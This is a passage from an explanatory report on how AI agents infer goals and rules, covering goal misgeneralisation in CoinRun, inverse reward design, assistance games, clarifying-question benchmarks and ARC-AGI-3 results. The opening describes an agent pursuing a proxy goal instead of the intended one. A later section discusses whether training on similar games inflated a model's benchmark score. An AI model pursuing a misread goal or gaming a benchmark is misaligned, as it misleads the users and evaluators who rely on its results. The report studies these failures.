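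The agent seemed to have learned to go right, but it might instead have learned to head for the wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference. The agent's actions therefore suggested a goal of going right, while its value estimates suggested a goal of reaching the wall, and neither suggested that it was seeking the coin.

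A maze experiment removed position as a factor. Agents learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, although nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

These results show that the failure is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often a language-model agent of 2026 would fail this way, because the agents were small networks, each trained on one game. The agents had also stopped learning before the test, so they could not learn from missing the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) let an agent keep learning in the changed levels without any reward, and reported that the agent then pursued the coin. Such levels can show an agent that the coin and the wall are no longer in the same place, but without reward they can't show which of the two earned the reward in training, so the method must choose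 between them using built-in assumptions.

### Instructions as evidence

The CoinRun agent behaved as though only one goal were possible. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should stay uncertain about the goal even when a designer has written the reward down. In their example, Alice designs a robot that she expects to encounter grass and dirt, and she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover. If it follows the reward literally, it drives straight through the lava.

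They treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, given the environment she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that she wrote down for features such as grass and dirt, $\tilde M$ the environment she pictured, and $w$ a candidate for her true weights. Then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature the robot would meet in $\tilde M$ if it followed the written reward. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing them. A candidate is probable if the written reward would have produced results that are good by that candidate's standard in the place Alice was thinking of.

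Alice's environment contained no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero. Any weight a candidate gives to lava is multiplied by zero and drops out of the formula. The written reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot should be as uncertain about lava as it was before reading the reward.

The database agent can reason the same way. If the manager said "rank them by total spending" before the refunds table existed, her instruction doesn't settle whether refunds should count. An agent that follows it literally may give the top rank to a customer who returned everything.

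A robot that is uncertain about lava will still drive through it if it maximises average value, because lava that is as likely to be good as bad has an average value of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore added risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to the bad possibilities, and their robot went around the lava. They tested it in small grid worlds where the robot knew which environment the designer had in mind. With a real request, the agent also has to guess which environment the person had in mind. A robot this cautious would also avoid new things that are harmless or useful.

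### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there. But a person who wants help explains what she is doing and shows the robot things she wouldn't bother with on her own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameters $\theta$ that determine it. Later work calls it an assistance game. Both players receive more reward if the robot understands the goal, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

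In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes many more. The person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. If the person makes two paperclips, she earns 1.04, and the robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she earns 1, and the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's, so doing what an expert would do alone isn't the best way to teach the robot.

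Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best pair of strategies needs to depend only on the current state of the world and the robot's probabilities over $\theta$. The robot doesn't need to remember every past exchange with the person, because its probabilities already contain all the useful information from those exchanges.

Those strategies can be hard to calculate. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that most earlier studies had about ten possible goals or fewer, and it studies an environment with about $10^{400}$. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for cases where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. For repeated interaction, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that learn to achieve at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best joint strategy's reward. It also proves that no efficient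 algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

The 2016 definition assumes that $\theta$ never changes and that the person knows its value. But a manager may change her mind, or may not yet have decided what "best" should mean.

### When a question is worth its cost

After the manager's first request, the agent gives spending 70% and loyalty 30%. Suppose that acting on the right reading is worth 10 and acting on the wrong one costs 20. If the agent acts at once on its best guess, it can expect

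$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1.$$

With a perfect answer, the agent would act on the right reading and earn 10, so the question is worth up to 9. Decision theorists call this the value of information. If the answer is wrong one time in ten, the agent can expect to earn 7, and the question is worth 6.

Asking also interrupts the manager. If that interruption takes 2 off the agent's payoff, the agent earns 8 by asking, and it should skip the question only if it is more than 14/15 (about 93.3%) sure of the goal. After the correction and the report on repeat orders it was 92.8% sure, so asking would still have been slightly better.

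An answer becomes less reliable over time if the goal can change. Suppose the manager's goal has a 5% chance at each step of switching to the other reading. Let $q$ be the chance that her goal now differs from her last answer. If the agent relies on that answer, its expected payoff is $10(1-q) - 20q = 10 - 30q$. If it asks again, it gets 8. So it should ask again once $q$ exceeds 1/15, or about 6.7%.

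| Steps since the answer | Chance that the goal now differs | Value of acting on the old answer | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 5% | 8.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 7.15 | 8 |
| 3 | 13.6% | 5.9 | 8 |

The agent should therefore ask again after two steps. (The chance at two steps is slightly below 10% because the goal may have flipped twice and returned.)

The calculation covers only one step, but a fresh answer also helps with later decisions. When asking reduces the reward by 2, the one-step rule still picks the best of three schedules. It asks every second step and averages 8.25 per step, compared with 8 for asking every step and 7.9 for asking every third step. When asking reduces the reward by 3, the rule asks every third step and averages 7.55, while asking every second step would average 7.75. An agent that ignores how an answer helps later will therefore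 sometimes ask too late.

The agent's choice of question also matters. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), an agent asked its designer to compare possible reward functions, choosing the comparisons that would reveal the most about the true reward. This method did substantially better in new environments than inferring the goal from a single written reward. The database agent would learn little by asking "Is this list all right?" if the person it asked would accept the list under either reading.

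### Did the rules change, or did the goal?

If the agent's results get worse, it may not know what to ask about, because the engineer may have changed the database or the manager may want something else. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent's capabilities correspond roughly to its understanding of the environment's rules, and its goal to the reward function. Predicting the rules and the reward separately can show which has changed.

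The agent predicts which state its action will lead to, then predicts the reward from the state it actually reaches. If the states stop matching its predictions but the rewards still fit the states, the rules have changed. If only the rewards stop matching, the goal has probably changed. An agent that predicts reward directly from its action would see the same fall in reward whether a query broke or the manager changed her mind.

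Suppose the manager scores each report, and her scores drop because either her goal or the rules have changed. If the agent initially gives each cause a 50% probability, and a drop is equally likely under both, the probabilities stay at 50%. The agent then checks its order totals against the accounts department's figures. A match is 95% likely if the rules still hold and 10% likely if they have changed. If the figures match, the probability that the goal changed rises to about 90%.

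This works only if the agent observes everything that affects the reward. If the engineer switches to soft deletes, the agent's queries return plausible lists that still include deleted customers. The states the agent sees match its predictions but its scores fall, so it wrongly concludes that the goal has changed.

An agent that misread the goal from the start can also get scores it didn't expect. A CoinRun agent that expected 10 points at the wall would be wrong as soon as the coin moved, although the reward had never changed. To tell a misreading from a change in the reward, the agent can look for a single goal that explains both the old and new results. Here "get the coin" explains both, so a misreading is the simpler explanation.

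In the office there are usually no scores. If nothing else the agent observes depends on the goal, it can't tell one goal from another. In one version of the assistance game, the robot first learns alongside the person and then works alone, with no further evidence about the goal $\theta$. The missing evidence does no harm while $\theta$ stays fixed. But if the goal has a 5% chance of flipping at each step, the last answer has about a 33% chance of being out of date after ten steps, and predicting the database better won't reduce that chance.

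The agent can use the manager's behaviour in place of a score, but her behaviour depends on both what she wants and whether the system works. If she stops opening the weekly report, she may have lost interest in it, or the link may be broken. The agent can test the link itself, but if the link works, it needs to ask her.

### Whether language-model agents ask

An agent in a game with a hidden win condition has nobody to ask. Several studies from 2026 gave language-model agents a user to ask, or at least a chance to ask questions, and counted how often they asked.

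*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) used seven versions of each of 48 tasks, such as setting file permissions and transcribing audio. One version was complete. In the others, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The paper reported 20,160 runs that paired five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four harnesses. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and obeyed the constraints in the complete version, whether or not its own instructions mentioned them.

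| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete versions with three of the harnesses, but in 26.6% with the fourth, so how often an agent asks depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. Nobody answered the questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to wait usually counted as a failure. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result from the complete version. With this adjustment, success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, but most of the loss remained because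 most runs had never asked.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from existing tasks to make 285 underspecified ones, and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. For example, the task "List top customers" doesn't say what "top" means. The results, from February 2026, count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every task with full instructions. It solved 47% of the underspecified tasks without asking questions and 78% when it could ask.

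Models differed widely in how often they asked questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its success rate rose from 69% without questions to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-5.2 without questions, possibly because it could find more of the missing information in the code.

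Vague wording was sometimes worse than leaving a detail out. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could make them notice it was missing. This fits the estimates in *AM-Bench*, where answers would have added 24 points when the goal was missing but less than 7 when it was ambiguous.

When an agent asks also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at fixed points in more than 6,000 runs. If $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on that information, they argue that its value at time $t$ is at most

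$$\text{VOI}(t) \le \text{VOI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big).$$

In the earlier example, a question worth 9 at the start would be worth at most 4.5 once half of the agent's work depended on its guess about the goal.

A study reported in May 2026 used tasks from *LHAW* to test how the timing of missing information affects agents' success. On MCP-Atlas, agents solved 40% of the tasks with a missing goal if nobody supplied it. They solved 78% if the goal arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths, and 39% at seven tenths. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but when it arrived nine tenths of the way through, agents solved 25% of the tasks, compared with 33% when they never got it. Some of these averages are based on only a few tasks. In another 300 sessions, agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way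 through, and Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average about halfway through. On average, both asked too late to get most of the benefit of knowing the goal.

### When users change their minds

Even an agent that has understood a request may have to abandon it when the user changes their mind. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 tasks, including programming, mathematics and database queries, into conversations in which a simulated user revises some requirements and withdraws others. The user then asks for the answer without restating the request in its final form. In September 2026 they reported that eight models earned full marks 58% to 64% of the time when the final request came in a single message, but only 18% to 26% of the time after the most heavily revised conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 59.2% to 18.4%.

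The length of the conversations doesn't explain the drop. In a control with the same number of turns but no revisions, the average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message. With revisions it was 0.469.

Zhang and colleagues then added a component that keeps a list of the requirements still in force. It raised the average score of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the model a perfect list raised the score only to 0.549. An agent can therefore be given the current requirements and still do much worse than if it had never seen the old ones.

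*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026) also found large losses among both frontier and openly available models. Its conversations contain exactly one change per turn, and only the final answer is checked exactly. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) observes that most tests of this kind, including the one by Rana and colleagues, schedule the changes in advance or tie them to progress on the task. In the conversations that Zhang and colleagues built, the user also states each change. An agent has much less information when a manager's priorities change and the manager doesn't say so.

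### How much asking is too much?

An agent has the most reason to ask frequent questions when a wrong guess would do serious harm, as it would before deleting records. Of the models that Pu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 asked questions most often and made the largest gain on code repair.

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks to asking questions: each one interrupts the person and delays the work, and asking too often erodes trust. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but over 300 runs Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions and GPT-5.2 asked about 500. A language model used to judge the exchanges flagged needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions.

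The two positions mostly disagree about how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong guess in the earlier example subtracts 1 instead of 20, acting at once is worth 6.7 and a perfect answer adds only 3.3. An interruption that subtracts 4 would then not be worth it, although it was clearly worth it when a mistake subtracted 20. A high rate of asking is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. A good agent would ask more when the stakes are high or the person isn't busy.

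Agents can adjust how many questions they ask when somebody tells them how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting for questions or that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, and its gain in partial credit fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. At work, an agent would usually have to judge for itself how busy the manager is.

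Asking often also helps only with gaps the agent notices. When Huang and colleagues left out the constraints, agents finished the work as often as before but seldom asked what they were allowed to do. Fully answering every question they asked would have raised success from zero to only 3.2%.

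## Can current systems work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short computer games that give an agent no instructions and no one to ask. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes tests of AI reasoning, released it in March 2026. An agent has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. No model scored above 1% at release, but by September one had scored 99.9% under one of two test setups. How much of that rise reflects better learning depends on how the games are scored and what information the surrounding software lets a model retain.

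### How the games work

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can use up to five action keys, an undo key and a way to select a cell. Nothing moves until the agent acts, though one action can set off a short animation. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but doesn't explain what winning involves.

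The designers used only ideas that people grasp without schooling: objects persist, things fall and bounce, one shape can be inside another, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to prevent the solution to one game from revealing the solution to another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

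Each game is designed to have at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes win by luck, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. In the game ar25, for example, the first level involves mirrored movement, and the second adds a mirror axis that the player can move. The designers set a general limit of one win per 10,000 tries for random play on a level, but random play wins the first level of another game, ls20, once in 355 tries.

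Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps 55 for its prize competition and tests commercial models on the other 55, the semi-private set, to produce their verified scores.

### What people can do

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants received $115 to $140 for taking part, plus $5 for each game they finished. They got the same prompt as the models and one attempt at each game. They were asked to wrap up after 20 minutes and cut off at 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

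A game qualified only if at least two of about ten people finished every level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule, and it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of twelve finished sp80.

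### How the scoring works

To set the baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the person in the middle (the slower of the middle two if the number is even). People who failed the level don't count. If $h$ is that person's number of actions and $a$ is the agent's, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

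If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The formula counts only actions that affect the game, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the agent's score.

Descriptions of the cap differ because ARC Prize changed the scoring in April 2026. At release, the baseline was the second-best person and no level could score above 100%. But in at least one level, a choice that players had to make before they could know better ruled out the lowest action count, so the baseline partly rewarded luck. A player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one could also end up below 100%. ARC Prize therefore moved the baseline to the median person and raised the cap to 115%, and ARC Prize's documentation records both changes. (The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text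 gives 115% as the maximum.)

Official runs also stop an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so an agent that completes a level scores at least about 4% for it. The agent that needed 100 actions in the example would have to stop at 50 and would score nothing.

Each level is weighted by its number, so the third level counts three times as much as the first. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes the first three at the human pace scores $(1+2+3)/15$, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 10%. Extra credit for a fast level can make up for a slow one, but not for an unfinished one. The final score is the average over all games.

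OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, so a perfect score is well above what an average person achieves.

### Scores from March to September 2026

The table gives verified scores on the semi-private games. The names in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

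| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Official | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Official | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Official | 0.18% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Official | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (high) | Official | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (max) | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (high) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

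An agent could score about 30% either by finishing every level with 82% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on levels with 30% of the total weight and failing the rest. Opus 5 seems closer to the second case. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it completed five public games that no model had completed before, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that four of those runs were at or above the human level. But models had completed only six of the 25 public games by then.

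GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the Standard harness has the same minimal design for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own context-management tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long conversations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks the results down by effort setting:

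| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at max effort to 60 at medium. More effort helped Astra a lot when it had only its notes, but made almost no difference when it kept its reasoning. With only notes, Astra may have needed the extra effort to reconstruct ideas it had already had. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences in the last column could be due to chance.

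ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That result almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter harness, because an agent that beat the baseline so often would score far above 62.7%. With that harness, Astra can work out the rules and goals of games like these at least as efficiently as the people who set the baseline.

### Does memory belong to the model or the test?

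The two harnesses came out of a dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize. ARC Prize originally held that official tests should use no harness built for the games, because a generally intelligent system wouldn't need such help. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses using three public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that such scores partly measure the ingenuity of the people who built the harness.

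In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official harness was holding its models back. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, that limit holds about 42 frames. Some levels take people more actions than that, and *ARC-AGI-3* mentions one that takes about 50.

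OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other used summaries instead of deletion. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. It recommended that tests comparing models use both settings, because they best match how people use its products.

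François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs. ARC Prize's policy is now to use the two harnesses to answer different questions and to report their results separately.

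Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private ones, so OpenAI's result doesn't show that Sol was better, despite that article's headline. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's official scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the paper's description.

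OpenAI has the stronger argument if the aim is to test whether a system can learn from experience. People keep their thoughts between moves, and a system that loses its reasoning after every action loses part of what it learned. The Standard harness is still useful because it tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. Researchers can also read those notes, whereas the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden.

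### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs and found three common errors. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out how it fitted into the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored 0%. Eight of the eleven people who tried this game finished it.

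Both models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 played ls20, which is about combining keys, as if it were Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball. Because the two games looked slightly alike, it used its actions to test rules that ls20 didn't have.

The third error was to win a level without working out its rules. Opus 4.7 did this in ka59, whose first level has two characters and two target outlines. It wrongly inferred that clicking teleported the active character, but the level was easy enough that it still won in 37 actions. The second level required the real mechanic, which involves matching shapes and pushing. Opus 4.7 turned its theory into a firmer rule, that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

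Its final score for ka59 was 2.04%. The game has seven levels, so the first carries 1/28 of the weight, or about 3.6%. A baseline of 28 actions would give very nearly the reported score:

$$\frac{1}{28}\left(\frac{28}{37}\right)^2 \approx 2.05\%.$$

Opus 4.7 completed the first level fairly efficiently while holding a false belief about its main action. Anyone who saw only that level's score would have thought it was learning well. Opus 4.7 also took the win as confirmation of the false belief, which strengthened it. An agent could avoid this by checking after each win whether its theory had predicted the steps that led there, as in the predictive checks described earlier.

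People found ka59 hard too, and five of the ten who tried it completed at most one level. The contrast between people and models is clearer in ar25, where nine of ten people completed at least five of the eight levels. Opus 4.7 identified the mirrored movement by its fourth step and won the first level. On the second level it discovered the movable axis, but then began to rely on nonexistent rules about punching holes and got no further.

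The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it, even if the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but didn't commit to it. In the ar25 environment, it named the mirror effect and then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris or Pong.

OpenAI's complaint about the harness suggests that GPT-5.5 may instead have kept reopening questions it had already settled because it couldn't see its earlier reasoning. Forgetting doesn't explain Opus 4.7's errors in ka59, which came from holding a false belief for too long. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is also less direct, because the model didn't return its reasoning in the default test. ARC Prize studied it in a separate mode that prompts a model to explain how it interprets the game.

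Later models seem better at turning observations into general rules. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's testers hadn't seen a model do before. ARC Prize found that Astra represented game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game. But these reports describe what the models did well. To find out whether the three errors persist, someone would have to compare the failed runs of Opus 5 and Astra with the winning strategies, as ARC Prize did for the older models.

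### World models written as programs

Some agents write their world model as a computer program, so that they can test it. The agent keeps a record of every transition it has seen. If $s_i$ is the state of the game before an action, $a_i$ the action and $s_{i+1}$ the state that follows, the agent looks for a program $f$ such that

$$f(s_i, a_i) = s_{i+1} \quad \text{for every transition in the record.}$$

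The agent runs the program on the whole record, and if any prediction is wrong, it rewrites the program and runs it again. Once the program reproduces the whole record, the agent can use it to try out long sequences of moves without making them in the game. The agent then plays the best sequence and compares each new frame with the program's prediction. If they differ, it goes back to rewriting the program.

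Suppose an agent has pressed a key five times, and each time a blue block moved one cell to the right. One program that reproduces this record moves the block right, and another moves it towards a yellow square, which happens to be on the right. Pressing the key again in the same place won't distinguish between them. The agent needs to get the block to the other side of the yellow square and press the key there, because the two programs then predict different results.

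Such an agent can learn more from one wrong prediction than the database agent can from one failed query, because the database agent's tool sometimes fails by chance. In ARC-AGI-3, recorded runs replay exactly, so a wrong prediction means that the program is wrong or leaves something out. What it leaves out may be invisible. For example, ls20 gives the player three lives, and a program that ignores the number of lives left could predict correctly until the player loses the last one.

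A simpler kind of world model is a map of the frames that the agent has visited and the actions that connect them. An entry called Blind Squirrel used one in a preview competition in the summer of 2025 and scored 6.71%. A map like this can guide an agent back to a place it has seen, but it can't predict what will happen somewhere new. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58%. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as informed search, in which an agent tries as many actions as it can and hopes to come across a winning combination. (The preview had only three hidden games, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table.)

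A program that predicts every frame doesn't contain the goal. The agent needs a second rule that identifies a winning state, and after one level it has only one example of a win. If the level ended when a character reached a target that was also the last empty space, the goal could be to reach the target or to fill every space. The CoinRun agent faced the same ambiguity, because its goal could have been to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level.

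The evidence that writing programs helps is mixed. The Duke harness let a model run Python code to search and transform its own history, and it solved the three public games then available in about as many actions as people needed. The company Symbolica solved the same three games with a different design, in which a main agent doesn't play the game itself but directs other agents and receives short summaries from them. Both designs keep old frames from filling the model's context, so the Duke comparison can't show whether the benefit came from running code or from better memory.

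Results from the open-source contest are similar. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won a 2026 milestone prize with an agent built on a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. It was the only one of the three winning agents that wrote code; the other two chose from the available actions. Yet Tufa Labs found that hand-written tools made the agent worse and that it did better when it improvised. The team credited its gains to better base models and to multimodality, the ability to process images as well as text.

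Astra's results suggest that an agent doesn't need to run a program to do well. ARC Prize doesn't give models a tool for running code by default, though it can't see whether a company runs tools behind its own interface. If Astra used none, it reached 99.9% by writing down rules and reasoning through them. An ablation could measure how much running code adds. The same model would write the same kind of rules in both conditions but could run them against its record in only one.

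### Seeing the grid and finding the rule

A model can also fail because it has trouble perceiving the game. People see each frame as a coloured picture, where a mirrored shape is obvious at a glance, but OpenAI notes that models receive the frame as text. A model that reads 4,096 symbols has to identify which cells form an object before it can work out how the object moves, so a low score could reflect trouble with either step.

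*ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception isn't the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game once it had a good harness. This shows that the model could read that game's frames well enough with help, but perception could still be hard in the game where the same harness left it at 0%, and reading frames could still take effort away from finding rules. The Tufa Labs result suggests that perception does matter, since that team thought images helped.

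A cleaner test would present the same game both as a grid and as a description of the objects and their positions. A model that did much better with the description would have trouble reading the grid, while one that failed both versions would have trouble finding the rules.

### Are the games still unfamiliar?

The games were designed to be new to every player, but the format has been public since the preview in 2025. A company could write thousands of similar games and train a model on them without seeing the private ones. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of those benchmarks, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt didn't give the colours.

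Opus 5 is the first model for which anyone has raised in detail the concern that training on similar games improved its ARC-AGI-3 score. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and hasn't explained the jump in its score. ARC Prize attributes the jump to stronger logical reasoning. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's separate set of private puzzle games, Opus 5 showed a much smaller improvement over the earlier Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

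An agent that can state a game's rules before its first move did not learn them by playing, yet ARC-AGI-3 gives it a higher score because it needs fewer actions to explore. Measuring efficiency as well as success therefore doesn't separate fast learning from prior knowledge.

The human data can help show whether an agent worked out a game or already knew it. For each level, *ARC-AGI-3* estimates the fewest actions that a player who understands the game would need, and compares this with the best result from people playing for the first time. The gap is roughly the number of actions that exploration takes. An agent that came close to the minimum on a game it had supposedly never seen would either be very lucky or already know a good deal about the game. Astra's lead over the median person doesn't show whether it had such knowledge, because the median person uses more actions than the best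 first-time player.

To guard against training on the format, ARC Prize designed the private games to have little overlap in mechanics with the public ones, so a model can't succeed just by memorising the public games. Astra's score of 99.9% on the semi-private games is strong evidence that its ability extends beyond any games it has practised. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of environment, such as an office database, where the objects have no visible shape and no screen shows when the model has won.

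### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can keep building on what it has learned within a game. Later levels add mechanics, and the earlier ones are meant to remain useful. This is virtual drift, where an old lesson needs an addition. The published design doesn't require any game to include real drift, where an old lesson becomes false. For example, a key that moves a block right in the first level might move it left in the fourth, with no announcement.

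In ka59, Opus 4.7 had to abandon a belief that had been wrong from the start. Correcting such a mistake doesn't show that an agent would give up a rule that was true for a hundred moves and then stopped being true. Giving up such a rule is harder in one respect, because the agent's record contains many correct observations that support it. A program-writing agent would at first reject the correct new program, because that program would fail to reproduce the old transitions. The agent would have to consider that the rule changed at some point and test each program only on the part of the record where it might apply.

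The games are also a limited test of whether an agent can work out its goal. The agent isn't told the goal, but it knows when it has reached it because the next level begins. The manager's database agent gets no such confirmation. Completed levels also stay completed, so an agent never has to check whether the goal it worked out still applies.

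## Do current systems notice when the rules change without warning?

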